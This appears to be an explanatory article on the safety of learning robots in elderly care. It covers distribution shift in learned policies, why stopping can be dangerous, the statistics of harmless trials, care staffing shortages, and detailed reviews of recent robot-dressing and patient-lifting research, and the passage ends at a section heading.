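# The safety of learning robots and AI assistants in elderly care and other physical work among unpredictable people

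## Why care work is hard for a learning machine, and what "safe" means

Care robots help people with everyday activities such as dressing, eating and moving about, keep them company, or watch for accidents. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues, 2026) groups them by what they do. Socially assistive robots talk with people, entertain them and give them reminders. Assistive robots, such as robotic arms and exoskeletons, help with bodily tasks. Service robots carry medicines or disinfect rooms, and some machines are teleoperated, meaning a person controls them from a distance. Cameras, radar and pressure mats often monitor for problems alongside the robots.

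Engineers used to write most of the behaviour of such machines by hand. Increasingly, the behaviour comes from a policy, a learned program that turns what the robot senses into its next movement, and nobody has written down what a policy will do in every case. That matters more in care than in most places where robots work, because the care recipient is often frail and the robot has to touch them or act on what they say.

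### One morning of care

A carer in a nursing home might look after a woman of 86 who has a tremor and early dementia. The carer wakes her at seven and asks if she wants to get up. She answers in dialect, slurring because her dentures are out, and the carer has to decide whether she meant yes. She sits up, swings her legs out of bed and feels dizzy. On the way to the chair her knees give way, and the carer takes her weight and lowers her slowly. As the carer pulls a cardigan sleeve over her hand, the hand shakes and a finger catches in the wool. Then she refuses the cardigan. A minute later she no longer recognises the carer and grabs the nearest thing, the carer's wrist.

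Feeding someone breakfast is no simpler. Stefik (2024), in *What AIs are not Learning (and Why)*, lists what can go wrong with a single strawberry, drawing on the work of Tapomayukh Bhattacharjee, whose laboratory at Cornell University builds feeding robots. The berry may be too big or unripe, squash under the fork or roll off the plate. The person may be swallowing, coughing, hiccupping or talking when the fork arrives, or may frown to ask for a pause. The tongue may be in the way. Something may bump the arm, or a fly may land on the food. Stefik adds that most papers about feeding robots concentrate on planning the arm's motion and leave out such events.

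The rooms are also difficult for robots, and Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues call both nursing homes and private homes "extreme" settings. Walkers, hoists and oxygen stands fill the corridors of a nursing home, and staff move the chairs and tables from one shift to the next. Private homes differ in floor plan, lighting and clutter, and noise in them can make speech recognition less reliable, adding to the problems caused by dialect and missing dentures.

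### How a policy learns, and where it goes wrong

In imitation learning, people record demonstrations, often by steering the robot through the task. Each recording is a long series of pairs, each consisting of the sensor readings *o* at one instant and the action *a* that the demonstrator made the robot take next. Training adjusts the policy π so that its output π(*o*) is as close as possible to *a*, averaged over all the pairs.

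That average covers only the recorded situations. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in a system's training data and those it meets in use. A robot trained by imitation can cause this shift through its own errors, even when the resident does nothing unexpected. A small error moves the arm slightly outside the positions in the demonstrations. The robot's next output is then based on unfamiliar input, so its next error is probably larger.

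This can build up quickly. Suppose a policy makes ten decisions a second for 50 seconds, 500 in all, and each one has a 0.1% chance of taking it into a position that no demonstration covered. If it always recovered at once, it would spend an average of half a step per run in such positions. If it never recovered, it would drift into one in 39% of runs and, averaged over all runs, spend about 107 of the 500 steps there. Real policies fall between these extremes, and demonstrators can record recoveries on purpose. Still, a low error rate on recorded data is weak evidence about how a whole run will go.

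It helps if the robot works in a closed loop, correcting its movements from what it senses as it moves, rather than in an open loop, where it replays fixed movements whatever the person does. But the corrections come from the same policy, so they are only as good as that policy's response to the situation.

Reinforcement learning replaces the demonstrator with trial and error. The designers write a numerical reward, such as points added for each centimetre the sleeve moves up the arm and points deducted for force on the skin, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total. A robot can't safely make thousands of mistakes on a frail arm, so most training takes place in simulation, with a simulated person whose movements the designers also specify. If that person never grabs the gripper, the policy gets no practice with grabbing. Training also gives no weight to anything missing from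 the reward, such as distress on the person's face.

Many newer robots start from a foundation model, a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. A vision-language-action model is a foundation model that takes images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Broad training probably widens the range of situations a robot can handle, but it doesn't show where that range ends. The policy consists of millions or billions of numbers, so an engineer can't look up the line of code that deals with a hand on the robot's wrist.

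People also behave differently with machines. A resident who has let carers dress her for years may stiffen when a robot arm comes near. Even perfect recordings of human carers would not include her reaction to the robot.

### Stefik's argument about missing skills

Stefik raised a more basic objection in 2024, that the training data did not contain the skills home care requires. People learn dexterity, communication and cooperation from early childhood, and those who go into care or surgery then practise under supervision before they work alone. The mainstream AI systems of the time learned from text and images that others had collected, without acting, experimenting or working with anyone.

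Datasets built for robots had a similar gap. Stefik's main example is BEHAVIOR-1K, a simulation benchmark with 1,000 everyday activities in 50 scenes and more than 5,000 objects. According to its own paper, it includes only activities that require no interaction with humans. A second dataset, from the robotics company Covariant, covers warehouse robots picking objects out of containers and also contains no physical contact or communication with people. A robot trained on such data may learn a good deal about handling cups and boxes but nothing about human behavior such as hiccuping.

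Stefik proposed training robots in stages, roughly as people train apprentices, on experience that includes people. Teleoperation does not solve the problem in general, because a severely disabled person steering a feeding robot can need 45 minutes for one bite.

Stefik argues from an inventory of skills and datasets, not from an experiment, and part of the argument is out of date. In 2024 it was fair to write that robotics outside computer vision had mostly stayed out of the shift to big data, but vision-language-action models have since changed that. The narrower point seems to hold up better. It still makes sense to ask whether a newer robot's training data include people who cough, refuse or grab, because more hours of folding laundry will not add those examples.

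Stefik also quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who estimates that a robot technology needs at least ten years of steady improvement after the laboratory demonstration to work 99.9% of the time, and ten more for each further nine. The recent pace of AI makes this timetable doubtful, but the percentages are still useful. If a robot feeds someone 90 mouthfuls a day, a 99.9% success rate means a failure about every eleven days, and whether that is tolerable depends on the kind of failure.

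### Hazard, risk and two kinds of failure

A task failure leaves the job undone, as when a feeding robot drops a strawberry on the floor. If the robot stabs the person's gum with the fork, that is a harmful failure, one that injures or endangers someone. A success rate counts both kinds of failure equally, so a robot that succeeds 95% of the time can be safer than one that succeeds 99% of the time, if the first fails by dropping food and the second by stabbing the person it is feeding.

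A hazard is a possible source of harm, such as a cup of hot tea. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be, so the same cup is riskier near someone with a hand tremor. Combining likelihood and severity requires judging how bad one harm is compared with another, which can't be settled by measurement alone. Suppose one robot bruises someone in 1 of 100 uses and another breaks a hip in 1 of 10,000. The second robot is riskier only if a broken hip is more than 100 times as bad as a bruise (most people would say it is, by a wide margin).

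Care also involves values other than avoiding injury. Zhong and Schmiedel (2025), in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, recruited 23 residents, carers, therapists, relatives and bystanders at a nursing home to discuss a robot that would fetch residents for therapy. In the interviews, people chose from cards that named 14 values. One card defined safety as being protected from danger, and others named autonomy, calmness and respect. Zhong and Schmiedel also describe earlier focus groups in several countries, where older adults and carers put autonomy ahead of other values except where safety was at risk. By that standard, a robot that puts the cardigan on the woman over her protest has wronged her, even though it has completed its task. Human carers face the same conflict when a confused person refuses necessary help, and they settle it case by case,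 often by coming back ten minutes later.

### Why stopping can hurt

A safe state is a harmless condition the robot can retreat to. For a factory arm behind a fence, reaching one is usually easy, because the power can be cut, the brakes hold the arm still, and people can walk away. That simplifies the task of a runtime safeguard, a separate mechanism that monitors the robot during use and limits, changes or stops its actions.

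When the woman is halfway between bed and chair, her weight hangs from a sling or rests on the robot's arms. If the robot freezes, the straps keep pressing on her and she may slide or try to climb out, and if it lets go, she falls. Usually the robot needs to lower her back onto the bed or finish the transfer, so it has to keep moving under control even when something has just gone wrong.

Stopping can also be dangerous during feeding. If a rigid fork stops between a person's teeth, they may bite it or jerk against it when they cough. The robot has to withdraw the fork gently, on a path clear of the lips and teeth, and stopping does nothing about food already in the mouth. If a robot stops while helping someone dress, a half-drawn sleeve can tie their arm to the machine. A fall detector that shuts down after a fault doesn't hurt anyone directly, but it can't call for help when someone falls.

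The safe state in care changes with the phase of the task, and sometimes the robot can't reach one for several seconds. It also depends on who is nearby. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues note that private homes have no formal on-site staff and often a long gap between visits. A robot that rightly stops while dressing someone at nine could leave them half dressed until noon, but one that stops whenever the person makes a small movement will never finish.

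Calling a robot safe is too vague to test without stating its operating conditions, which are the people, places and tasks it is meant for. For example, a robot might be meant to dress a seated adult without dementia while a carer is in the room. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use in those conditions.

### What harmless trials prove

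Much of the evidence that a new robot is safe consists of trials in which nobody got hurt. Surgeons face the same problem when judging risk from operations without complications. For such cases, Eypasch and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the "rule of three", which Hanley had published in 1983. Under this rule, after *n* trials without harm, the upper 95% confidence bound on the harm rate is about 3/*n*.

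If each trial independently causes harm with probability *p*, the chance of *n* harmless trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The bound is the largest *p* for which this chance is at least 5%, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Eypasch and colleagues recommend this approximation for *n* above 30. For 36 trials it gives 8.3%; the exact value is 8.0%.

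| Trials without harm | Upper 95% bound on the harm rate | Harm to one person at that rate, with two dressings a day |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 8.3%, or 1 in 12 | about 61 times a year |
| 300 | 1%, or 1 in 100 | about 7 times a year |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 | about once in 14 years |

Even the last row comes to about seven harms a year in a home with 100 residents. In the surgical series that Eypasch and colleagues examined, no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. But the upper bounds on the risk still ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series.

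Thirty-six trials without an injury are too few to rule out that a robot hurts one person in twelve, but that bound is not a best estimate of the risk. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using the bound as a cautious figure in later decisions can backfire. They prefer to combine the trial results with whatever else is known. For a robot arm too weak to break skin, that approach would justify a lower estimate of cuts. For a newly trained policy, there may be little prior knowledge to add, and people will disagree about it.

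The rule makes two assumptions that are doubtful for care robots. The first is that the trials are independent, but 300 dressings of ten volunteers are not 300 independent trials if harm depends mostly on who is being dressed. If it depends only on that, the sample is ten people and the exact bound is 26%. The second is that the trials resemble real use. Tests on healthy volunteers who sit still are weak evidence of safety with a resident who grabs, and retraining the policy produces a different program, to which the old count only partly applies.

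Trials can also seem harmless because nobody noticed the injuries. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who review medical evidence, says that the value of finding no harm depends on how thoroughly the investigators looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. A bruise, for example, can appear the next day. If the investigators catch only half the injuries, the upper bound on the injury rate after 300 trials with none recorded doubles from 1% to 2%.

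### The harm of leaving care undone

These figures compare a robot with a world without harm, but care recipients already face harm without robots. A person whom nobody helps out of bed may lie there for hours, or may try to get up alone and fall. Some argue that if a robot would cause less harm than this lack of help, keeping it out of care until its safety is beyond doubt also hurts people.

Care staff are under pressure. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, counted an average of 5 long-term care workers per 100 people aged 65 and over in 2023, the same as in 2013, although demand had grown. Norway had 13.0 and Greece 0.2. Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare estimated in *第９期介護保険事業計画に基づく介護職員の必要数について* that the country will need 2.72 million care workers in fiscal 2040, 570,000 more than the roughly 2.15 million it had in fiscal 2022. The workforce then shrank to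 2.126 million in fiscal 2023, the first fall since long-term care insurance began in 2000, according to The Japan News' *Nursing care workers in Japan fall to 2.13 million* (2025).

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Employment Projections* (2026), expects the American economy to add 5.9 million jobs from 2025 to 2035. About one in seven of these, or 847,300, will be for home health and personal care aides, according to Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country* (2026). In England, the vacancy rate in adult social care has fallen to 6.2%, the lowest since 2015/16, Peart (2026) reports in *Social care vacancy rate falls to decade low but challenges ahead*. That is still about three times the rate in the wider economy and leaves around 96,000 posts empty.

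There is less evidence about the harm that undone care causes. *The state of health care and adult social care in England 2024/25*, from the care regulator, the Care Quality Commission, cites an analysis in which the share of older people with council-funded long-term care fell from 8.2% in 2003/04 to 3.6% in 2023/24. Some of those without council funding will have paid for care themselves or relied on relatives, so the drop doesn't measure how many went without care. The OECD finds that older people often do not receive the care they need and that their health can worsen as a result, but this finding concerns prevention, primary care and poor coordination between services more than missed washes or unassisted transfers. It is hard to doubt that undone care hurts people, but a comparison with a robot would need an estimate of the harm per missed transfer or skipped meal, which none of these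 figures provides.

People can also disagree about what a care robot should be compared with. The Straits Times' *Who will care for South Korea's elderly?* reports that South Korea is projected to be short of about 116,000 eldercare workers by 2028, while a union counts nearly 2.3 million people who are qualified as caregivers but don't work in the field. Lee Kyu-yong of the Korea Labor Institute blames wages and working conditions. If Lee is right, better pay would fill some of the empty posts, and the robot should be compared with a carer who has enough time. Where the realistic alternative is no carer at all, the robot has to meet a lower standard, but nobody is there to help when it stops halfway through a task.

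## Dressing a person who moves

In an American survey cited in *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 92% of nursing-home residents and people cared for at home needed help getting dressed. Putting a cardigan on someone is much harder for a robot than folding one.

Cloth has no fixed shape, so a short list of numbers can't describe where all of it is. Clegg, Erickson and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Collaborate from Simulation for Robot-Assisted Dressing*, noted that clothing hides the body, which makes it hard to observe progress and to predict the result of the next movement. A camera may show a smooth sleeve while a thumb is bent back inside it. The robot also can't stay away from the person, because its gripper moves close to the skin and the sleeve passes every pull on to the arm.

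Most earlier systems simplified the problem by having the person hold still. *Force-Constrained Visual Policy* (2023), which keeps the garment's force on the body below a threshold, explicitly assumes this. The assumption lets the robot scan the whole bare arm first and rely on that scan once cloth covers the arm. But it rules out anyone with a tremor, and holding an arm out is tiring even for healthy people. Most of the volunteers in Hao and colleagues' first round of sessions, all in their twenties, had tired arms by the end.

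Many systems also stop after one sleeve. Once the first sleeve of a coat is on, it holds the rest of the garment close to the body and leaves less room for the second arm. In *Dual-Arm Robot-Assisted Dressing with Differentiable Clothing Simulation*, Liu, Han and Wang (2026) built a two-armed system for coats that distinguishes two kinds of arm movement. In passive movement, the arm follows the garment to reduce its pull, and in active movement, the person moves the arm towards a target of their own. The system estimates which kind is happening and uses that to predict the arm's path. Liu, Han and Wang trained it on 2,000 simulated dressings of each kind, with the active arms moving towards randomly chosen points. This training probably covers someone reaching for a cup better than someone who suddenly pulls her arm back because the wool scratches.

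### How "Dressing in Motion" follows the arm

For part of the task, *Dressing in Motion* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that the arm stays still. Its robot learned by imitation from 210 demonstrations, which operators recorded by steering it with a 3D mouse. The people in the demonstrations held their arms still, in various poses, so a moving arm is a distribution shift by design. The method handles this with a separate tracking step rather than demonstrations of movement.

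A depth camera above and in front of the seated person produces a point cloud, a set of points in space that lie on the visible surfaces. The software keeps the points around the arm, sleeve and skin mixed together, and combines them with the position of the gripper into an observation *o*. A diffusion policy, which produces movements by removing noise, then plans what to do. In training, the computer takes a movement *a* from a demonstration, adds random noise ε, and adjusts a network so that it can recover the noise. The quantity to minimise, averaged over the demonstrations, is

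‖ε − ε_θ(*o*, *aᵏ*, *k*)‖²

where *aᵏ* is the movement at noise level *k* and ε_θ is the network's estimate of the noise. In use, the process starts from pure noise and removes the estimated noise step by step until a short sequence of gripper movements remains.

Unlike simpler imitation methods, a diffusion policy can represent several good actions for the same situation. If some demonstrators steered the sleeve over a bent elbow and others steered it under, a diffusion policy can pick one of the two routes, while a policy that averages them will steer into the elbow.

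The policy predicts eight movements at a time, and the robot carries out four of them before the policy plans again. The person's arm can move in the meantime, so a faster routine tracks the part that the cloth hasn't covered yet. It treats the shoulder as a source of heat and calculates how the heat would spread over the points on the arm and garment in a short time. The temperature falls smoothly along the arm, so it shows where each point lies between shoulder and hand. Points on the garment and its wrinkles break this pattern, and the routine discards them. It then selects 96 points on the bare arm next to the edge of the sleeve and finds the rotation and shift that best line up this patch with the same patch as it was when the policy made its plan. That takes less than 10 milliseconds.

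The last step moves the planned position of the gripper by the same amount, up to a limit. If *T* is the estimated motion of the arm, the correction is *T* to the power λ, where (leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero)

λ = min(1, ρ / ‖log *T*‖)

Here ‖log *T*‖ measures the size of the motion and ρ is the limit. For small motions, λ is 1 and the gripper moves with the arm. If the arm has moved by twice the limit, the gripper moves by half that amount. The correction changes only the gripper's position, not its angle.

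The limit keeps the gripper from lunging after a sudden movement or a bad camera reading. It also restricts how closely the gripper can follow fast or large movements, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge, and a gripper that falls behind the arm may pull on the sleeve. They leave force feedback for later work. If a finger catches in the wool under the sleeve, the visible points may hardly change, and the policy has no other way to detect it.

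### Nine volunteers, 36 trials

Sun and colleagues recruited six men and three women, between 162 and 185 cm tall, but do not report their ages or mention any impairments. Each participant sat beside the robot while it dressed them in a vest, a shirt or a windbreaker. The six arm motions were up and down, side to side, back and forth, waving, using a phone and receiving an object.

In the study by Sun and colleagues, the participant kept their arm still until it was in the sleeve and only then started to move. The paper lists this as a limitation, because earlier movement can spoil the alignment between the hand and the opening. This matters a lot in care, where a person who doesn't want the cardigan is likely to pull away just as it approaches.

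The paper gives its main result "over all 252 trials", but only 36 of those tested the new method. Each participant did 28 trials, with two garments and two motions for each of seven methods. Each method therefore had about 12 trials per garment and six per motion. One comparison method seems to be missing from the tables, which list only six methods, enough for 216 trials. The conclusion mentions six baselines besides the new method, and the 1,470 simulated trials (70 for each method at each of three speeds) also imply seven methods.

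With the new method, the sleeve ended up covering 88% of the arm's length on average. The success rate was 89%, consistent with 32 successes out of 36. In simulation, both figures had averaged above 95%. The other methods did worse overall, and participants rated the new one higher for comfort and freedom of movement. The most informative comparison is with the same system without its correction for arm motion.

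| Mean dressing ratio | With the correction | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Vest | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Shirt | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Windbreaker | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Each of the four simple motions (up and down, side to side, back and forth, waving) | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Using a phone | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Receiving an object | 0.50 | 0.60 |

Among the garments, the correction improved results only for the windbreaker. Among the motions, it improved results for the four simple ones but not for the two that most resemble what a person would do at home. The samples are small, though. With six trials, five complete sleeves and one complete failure would give a mean of 0.83.

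The 0.50 for receiving an object is also hard to interpret. The plots label the success rate as success at sleeve insertion, which took place while the arm was still. If four of the 36 trials failed at that stage and left the arm bare, they would account for nearly all of the missing coverage (4 of 36 is 11%, and the mean fell 12% short). The low figure would then be due more to failed insertions than to the reach. Sun and colleagues don't say at which stage the trials failed, so this is only a guess.

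A further 150 trials tested how much movement the method tolerates. The arm swung horizontally or vertically over distances of 20 to 100 cm, at 0.2 to 1.0 swings a second. Dressing got noticeably worse when the swings were both large and fast, at 80 to 100 cm and 0.8 to 1.0 a second. If 80 cm is the full width of a smooth swing, the hand reaches about 2 metres a second at 0.8 swings a second, so the method tolerates a fairly generous range of deliberate movement. But all the swings were rhythmic, and tremors are much smaller and higher in frequency, so the trials provide little evidence about how the method handles tremors or a single sudden jerk.

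As a precaution, the robot had a threshold of 120 newtons (N), roughly the weight of 12 kg, for the force at its tool, and another for the momentum of its joints. The paper doesn't report how hard the robot pulled, and the force may have been far lower. Still, a threshold that high would not protect a frail arm from a moderately strong pull, and other dressing robots stop at much lower forces.

### Adding force readings

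Hao and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University trained their policy by reinforcement learning in simulation, again on still arms, because the simulator couldn't model cloth on a moving arm reliably. They then used it to dress eight people aged 21 to 29 who moved, and recorded camera images and forces from 192 dressings. Finally, they retrained the policy on these recordings.

Retraining required a reward for each moment, and nobody had measured progress moment by moment. So a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, compared 4,000 pairs of images and labelled the one in which the jacket was further on. Another 4,000 labels simply favoured the later image. From both sets, a second model learned to score progress. The reward was

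*r* = progress − 0.1 × min(1, *f*/8)²

where *f* is the force in newtons. About 95% of the recorded forces were below 8 N, which is why the formula uses that number.

The penalty stops growing at 8 N, so a pull of 18 N incurs the same penalty as one of 9 N. Presumably strong pulls were rare enough in the recordings that this mattered little for the average dressing. But the rare strong pulls matter most for safety, and to limit them the robot depended on a fixed rule that ended the trial if the force passed 18 N.

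The force reading also changes how the network processes the image. At several layers, the network calculates two sets of numbers from the force, then multiplies the visual features by one set and adds the other. The same image can therefore lead to a different movement when the sleeve is tight, which helps somewhat with snags under the cloth.

In the main test, twelve people aged 21 to 39 went through a total of 264 dressings, 168 with the new method and the rest with two older ones. The two garments had long, narrow sleeves that didn't stretch. Participants copied six motions from videos and improvised a seventh. On average the sleeve covered 85% of the whole arm and 74% of the upper arm. In the matched comparison of 48 trials per method, the new method covered more of the arm than *Force-Constrained Visual Policy*, and participants typically agreed that its force was appropriate and the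 process comfortable.

The robot did worst when people lowered their arms, covering only 60% of the whole arm and 40% of the upper arm. The cloth hid almost all of the lowered arm. Some participants found it hard to lower an arm in a long sleeve and pulled the gripper down hard, and in one failure the garment caught beneath the elbow. Hao and colleagues suggest that the training data lacked such strong pulls because the earlier garments had wide or elastic sleeves. This result seems more worrying than the low score for receiving an object in Sun and colleagues' study, because it rests on 24 trials and letting the arm sink is the first thing a tired person does.

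In another failure, a participant scratched their head, and the gripper turned inward too early and moved sideways in front of their body.

The system also took about one second per step, long enough for an arm moving at half a metre per second to travel 50 cm. The robot's joints gave way somewhat under load, which reduces the effect of this delay. Every trial began with the arm within the robot's reach, and most movement came after the arm was partly in the sleeve, so this study too mostly left out movement during the garment's approach.

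The 0.85 here and the 0.88 in "Dressing in Motion" can't be ranked against each other, because the motions differed and one of the garments in that study was a vest. Hao and colleagues' figure is based on nearly five times as many trials.

### A safety layer that stops and asks

*Hybrid Control Strategies for Safe and Adaptive Robot-Assisted Dressing* (Rafiq, James and colleagues, 2025) focuses on what a robot should do once the cloth has caught. The robot, at the University of Sheffield, follows a path through the person's wrist, elbow and shoulder and updates it using a camera. Added hand-written rules act as a safeguard while the robot is running.

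Rafiq and colleagues based their force thresholds on 28 dressings, in which an occupational therapist used a device with force sensors to pull a sleeve over the arms of seven healthy volunteers. The volunteers held their arms in the stiff postures common after a stroke. The researchers classed forces up to 15 N as normal, 15 to 35 N as a possible snag, and above 35 N as hazardous.

The robot pauses when the force exceeds 35 N, and a chatbot asks in writing whether the person can free the garment. If so, the robot switches to a mode in which the person can push it by hand, free the cloth and then tell it to resume. Otherwise, it draws the gripper back and tries a slightly different path. If that keeps failing for 40 seconds, it returns to its starting position. If the person types that it hurts, the robot slows down. It aborts the dressing if the person asks for a speed below its minimum.

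The researchers caused snags on purpose, such as by trapping the fabric against the robot's frame. With the person's help, the system resolved 25 of 31 serious snags, and the person chose to abort in the other six. Working alone, it resolved 20 of 23 and timed out on the other three. In three dressings without any of these rules, the force climbed to between 40 and 60 N, too low to trigger a 120 N threshold, and the participant had to press the emergency stop every time.

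In one log, the robot kept dressing the participant for 7.6 seconds with the cloth already caught, while the force rose from 15 N to the safeguard's threshold of 35 N. The robot then paused within 5 milliseconds and resumed about 5 seconds later, after the participant had fixed the sleeve. A lower threshold would stop the robot sooner but cause more false alarms.

Only two people took part, both healthy members of the research group. They knew what a snag was, had a hand free, and could read the question and type an answer. Someone with dementia might be unable to do any of this and would depend on the automatic recovery, which Rafiq and colleagues say struggled with complex snags. Aborting also leaves the person with a sleeve half on. In two of the three trials of the pain rule, dressing stopped at the elbow.

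### What the MIT guarantee assumes about the person

Trials can't cover everything a person might do, but a mathematical guarantee might cover what they miss. *Provably Safe and Efficient Motion Planning with Uncertain Human Dynamics* (Li, Figueroa and colleagues, 2021) proves that a robot at MIT will either avoid contact with the person or touch them only gently.

The second option is essential in dressing. A planner that must avoid all contact has to stay clear of everywhere the arm might go, but a tight armhole forces the gripper to stay near the arm. As Li and colleagues explain, such a planner may simply freeze. They therefore set a ceiling on the strength of a possible impact, which they calculate as

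Ω = (*e* + 1) × ‖*v*_R − *v*_H‖ / (1/*m*_R + 1/*m*_H)

where *v*_R and *v*_H are the velocities of the robot and the hand, *m*_R and *m*_H are their masses, and *e* describes how much they bounce. Suppose the robot's moving mass is 4 kg, the arm's is 2 kg and there is no bounce. With the ceiling of 1 from the dressing experiment, the two may then meet at up to 0.75 metres a second.

The planner uses a statistical model to predict where the hand could be, and how fast it could be moving, over the next few steps. It draws a region around these possibilities and accepts a path only if the robot would be safe for every position and speed in the region. If the planner finds no such path, the robot finishes its last safe plan and stops. The proof shows that the person stays safe for the entire run with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small number that the designer chooses. This is much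 stronger than a guarantee for each step, because small risks at each step add up over a run.

The proof depends on several assumptions about the person:

- The person is predictable in principle. Given the same positions of hand and robot, the hand always makes the same next move.
- The hand's movement is smooth, including during a collision.
- Once the robot has stopped, the person stays in the workspace and never gets hurt.

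For dressing, Li and colleagues also assume that the elbow never bends and the shoulder stays in place.

A care recipient can break all of these in one morning. A woman who held out her arm for the cardigan may grab the robot a minute later from the same position, because she no longer recognises what is happening. The model takes only positions as input, so it cannot distinguish the two situations. Even if the robot has stopped halfway up her sleeve, she can hurt herself by pulling.

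Another weakness is that the formula limits only the difference in speed at impact. When a sleeve snags, the gripper and the arm may move slowly together, so Ω is close to zero while the cloth pulls hard. The guarantee covers the real hazard of being hit by the robot, but not the snags that the Sheffield safeguard was built for.

The proof requires very wide safety margins. To make the robot useful, Li and colleagues instead fixed the margin at two standard deviations of the model's prediction in their experiments, so the proof doesn't strictly apply to the robot they tested. The robot made no unsafe contact in simulation. The dressing test was a case study of one person being put into a sleeveless jacket, with her fist already in the armhole. When the gripper had to stay within 8 cm of the arm, the robot finished in 29 seconds, against 224 seconds for a planner that only avoided contact.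 With a 9 cm limit, the two were about equally fast. The test shows that allowing gentle contact can make dressing practical, but it isn't evidence that the guarantee holds for real people.

### Whether anyone got hurt

A dressing ratio measures where the sleeve ended up. A robot that drags a sleeve to the shoulder over a bent-back thumb scores 1.0, while one that lets go at the wrist because the person has pulled away scores close to zero, even though letting go may have been right. Neither Sun and colleagues nor Hao and colleagues mention an injury, but they also don't describe checking for bruises or sore joints afterwards.

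If nobody was hurt in either study, the rule of three gives an upper 95% bound on the harm rate of 8.3% for the 36 trials of Sun and colleagues' method and 1.8% for Hao and colleagues' 168 trials. Using all 252 of Sun and colleagues' trials would lower their bound to 1.2%, but those trials covered seven different programs, some of which hardly got the sleeve on. Even a 1.8% rate would mean about 13 harmful dressings a year for a person whom the robot dresses twice a day.

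If harm depends only on who is being dressed, though, the samples shrink to nine and twelve people, and the bounds rise to 28% and 22%. These bounds don't mean that the robots are likely to be that dangerous. Most of the forces Hao and colleagues recorded were below 8 N, which is some reason to expect few injuries among people like the volunteers.

There is less reason to expect the same for care recipients. The volunteers whose ages are known were all under 40. A pull that a 25-year-old barely notices could tear the skin of an 86-year-old or hurt a shoulder that is stiff after a stroke. Rafiq and colleagues say their thresholds would need adjusting for elderly people and stroke patients. The therapist's measurements came from healthy people imitating stiff arms, so even 35 N may be too high for an arm that is actually stiff.

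## Lifting a person from bed to wheelchair

Letting go is more dangerous for a lifting robot than for a dressing robot, because the person falls instead of being left with a sleeve half on. Lifting also takes much more force. The Sheffield dressing robot paused when the pull on the garment passed 35 N, whereas holding up a 50 kg person takes about 490 N throughout the lift.

People want machines for this task because lifting by hand injures carers. Carers in Japan move someone from a bed to a wheelchair 40 times a day on average, according to *The strong robot with the gentle touch* (2015), a press release from the Japanese research institute RIKEN. The figure is probably rough, since RIKEN's *RIBA-II, the next generation care-giving robot* (2011) gives the same number for lifts from a futon on the floor. The injury data is better. In 2017, American nursing assistants had 166 cases per 10,000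 workers of muscle and joint disorders serious enough to keep them off work, compared with 30.5 for all occupations. *Safe Patient Handling*, from the US workplace safety agency OSHA, attributes these disorders largely to lifting and moving patients by hand.

A patient hoist takes the weight off the carer. The carer puts a sling under the person and hooks its straps to a bar, which a motor or hydraulic pump then raises. But people fall from hoists too. The MHRA (2026), Britain's medical device regulator, issued a safety alert about hoists and slings in September. It received 22 reports of deaths during transfers between 2015 and 2025, or two a year, according to LBC's *Patient hoist ‘failures’ linked to deaths and life-changing injuries, health officials warn*. Patient Safety Learning's *National Patient Safety Alert. Patient hoists and slings (all types)* (2026), which contains the text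 of the alert, lists common causes including worn or missing hooks and clips, slings that don't fit the hoist, and strap loops that the carer has attached wrongly.

The US FDA's *TPLC*, a database of medical device problems, contains 480 reports since 2021 that mention a fall from one class of patient lift, 180 that mention fractures and 153 that mention head injuries. Nobody records how many transfers went well, so these counts don't give a rate.

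### RI-MAN, RIBA and ROBEAR

Between 2006 and 2015, RIKEN built a series of robots meant to lift people in their arms. The first was RI-MAN. Its successor, RIBA, could carry a person weighing up to 61 kg between a bed and a wheelchair, according to RIKEN's *New robot to reduce burden on care facilities* (2009). RIBA-II could crouch and pick up 80 kg from floor level. ROBEAR weighed 140 kg, 90 kg less than RIBA-II.

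*Into My Arms* (Miller, Almheiri and colleagues, 2026) describes the robots of this period as semi-autonomous. They followed a path that engineers had set in advance, while a carer did key parts of the job, such as lifting the person's legs, and adjusted the movement for the person's height. With ROBEAR, the carer either guided its arm by hand or used a tablet, according to CIO's *Japan's teddy bear nurse robot gets a softer touch*.

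In 2009, RIKEN expected robots like RIBA to reach the market in the near future. Two years later, it said that functional limitations had kept them off the market, and its industrial partner hoped to sell robots like RIBA-II instead. In February 2015, RIKEN wrote that no care facility had deployed a robot to lift people from bed to wheelchair. The centre that built ROBEAR closed at the end of March, five weeks after presenting it, and the project ended at RIKEN. The project's leader, Toshiharu Mukai, told CIO that a commercial product would have to be much simpler and cheaper.

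Size was another obstacle. *Humanoid Robot RHP Friends* (Benallegue, Lorthioir and colleagues, 2024) gives ROBEAR's base as 80 by 80 cm, too wide for a standard Japanese doorway of about 60 cm, although RIKEN had advertised retractable legs for getting through doors. However good its software is, a robot that holds a heavy person out in front of its body needs strong motors and either a wide base or a lot of weight to keep it from tipping over.

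### How AIREC learned to lift

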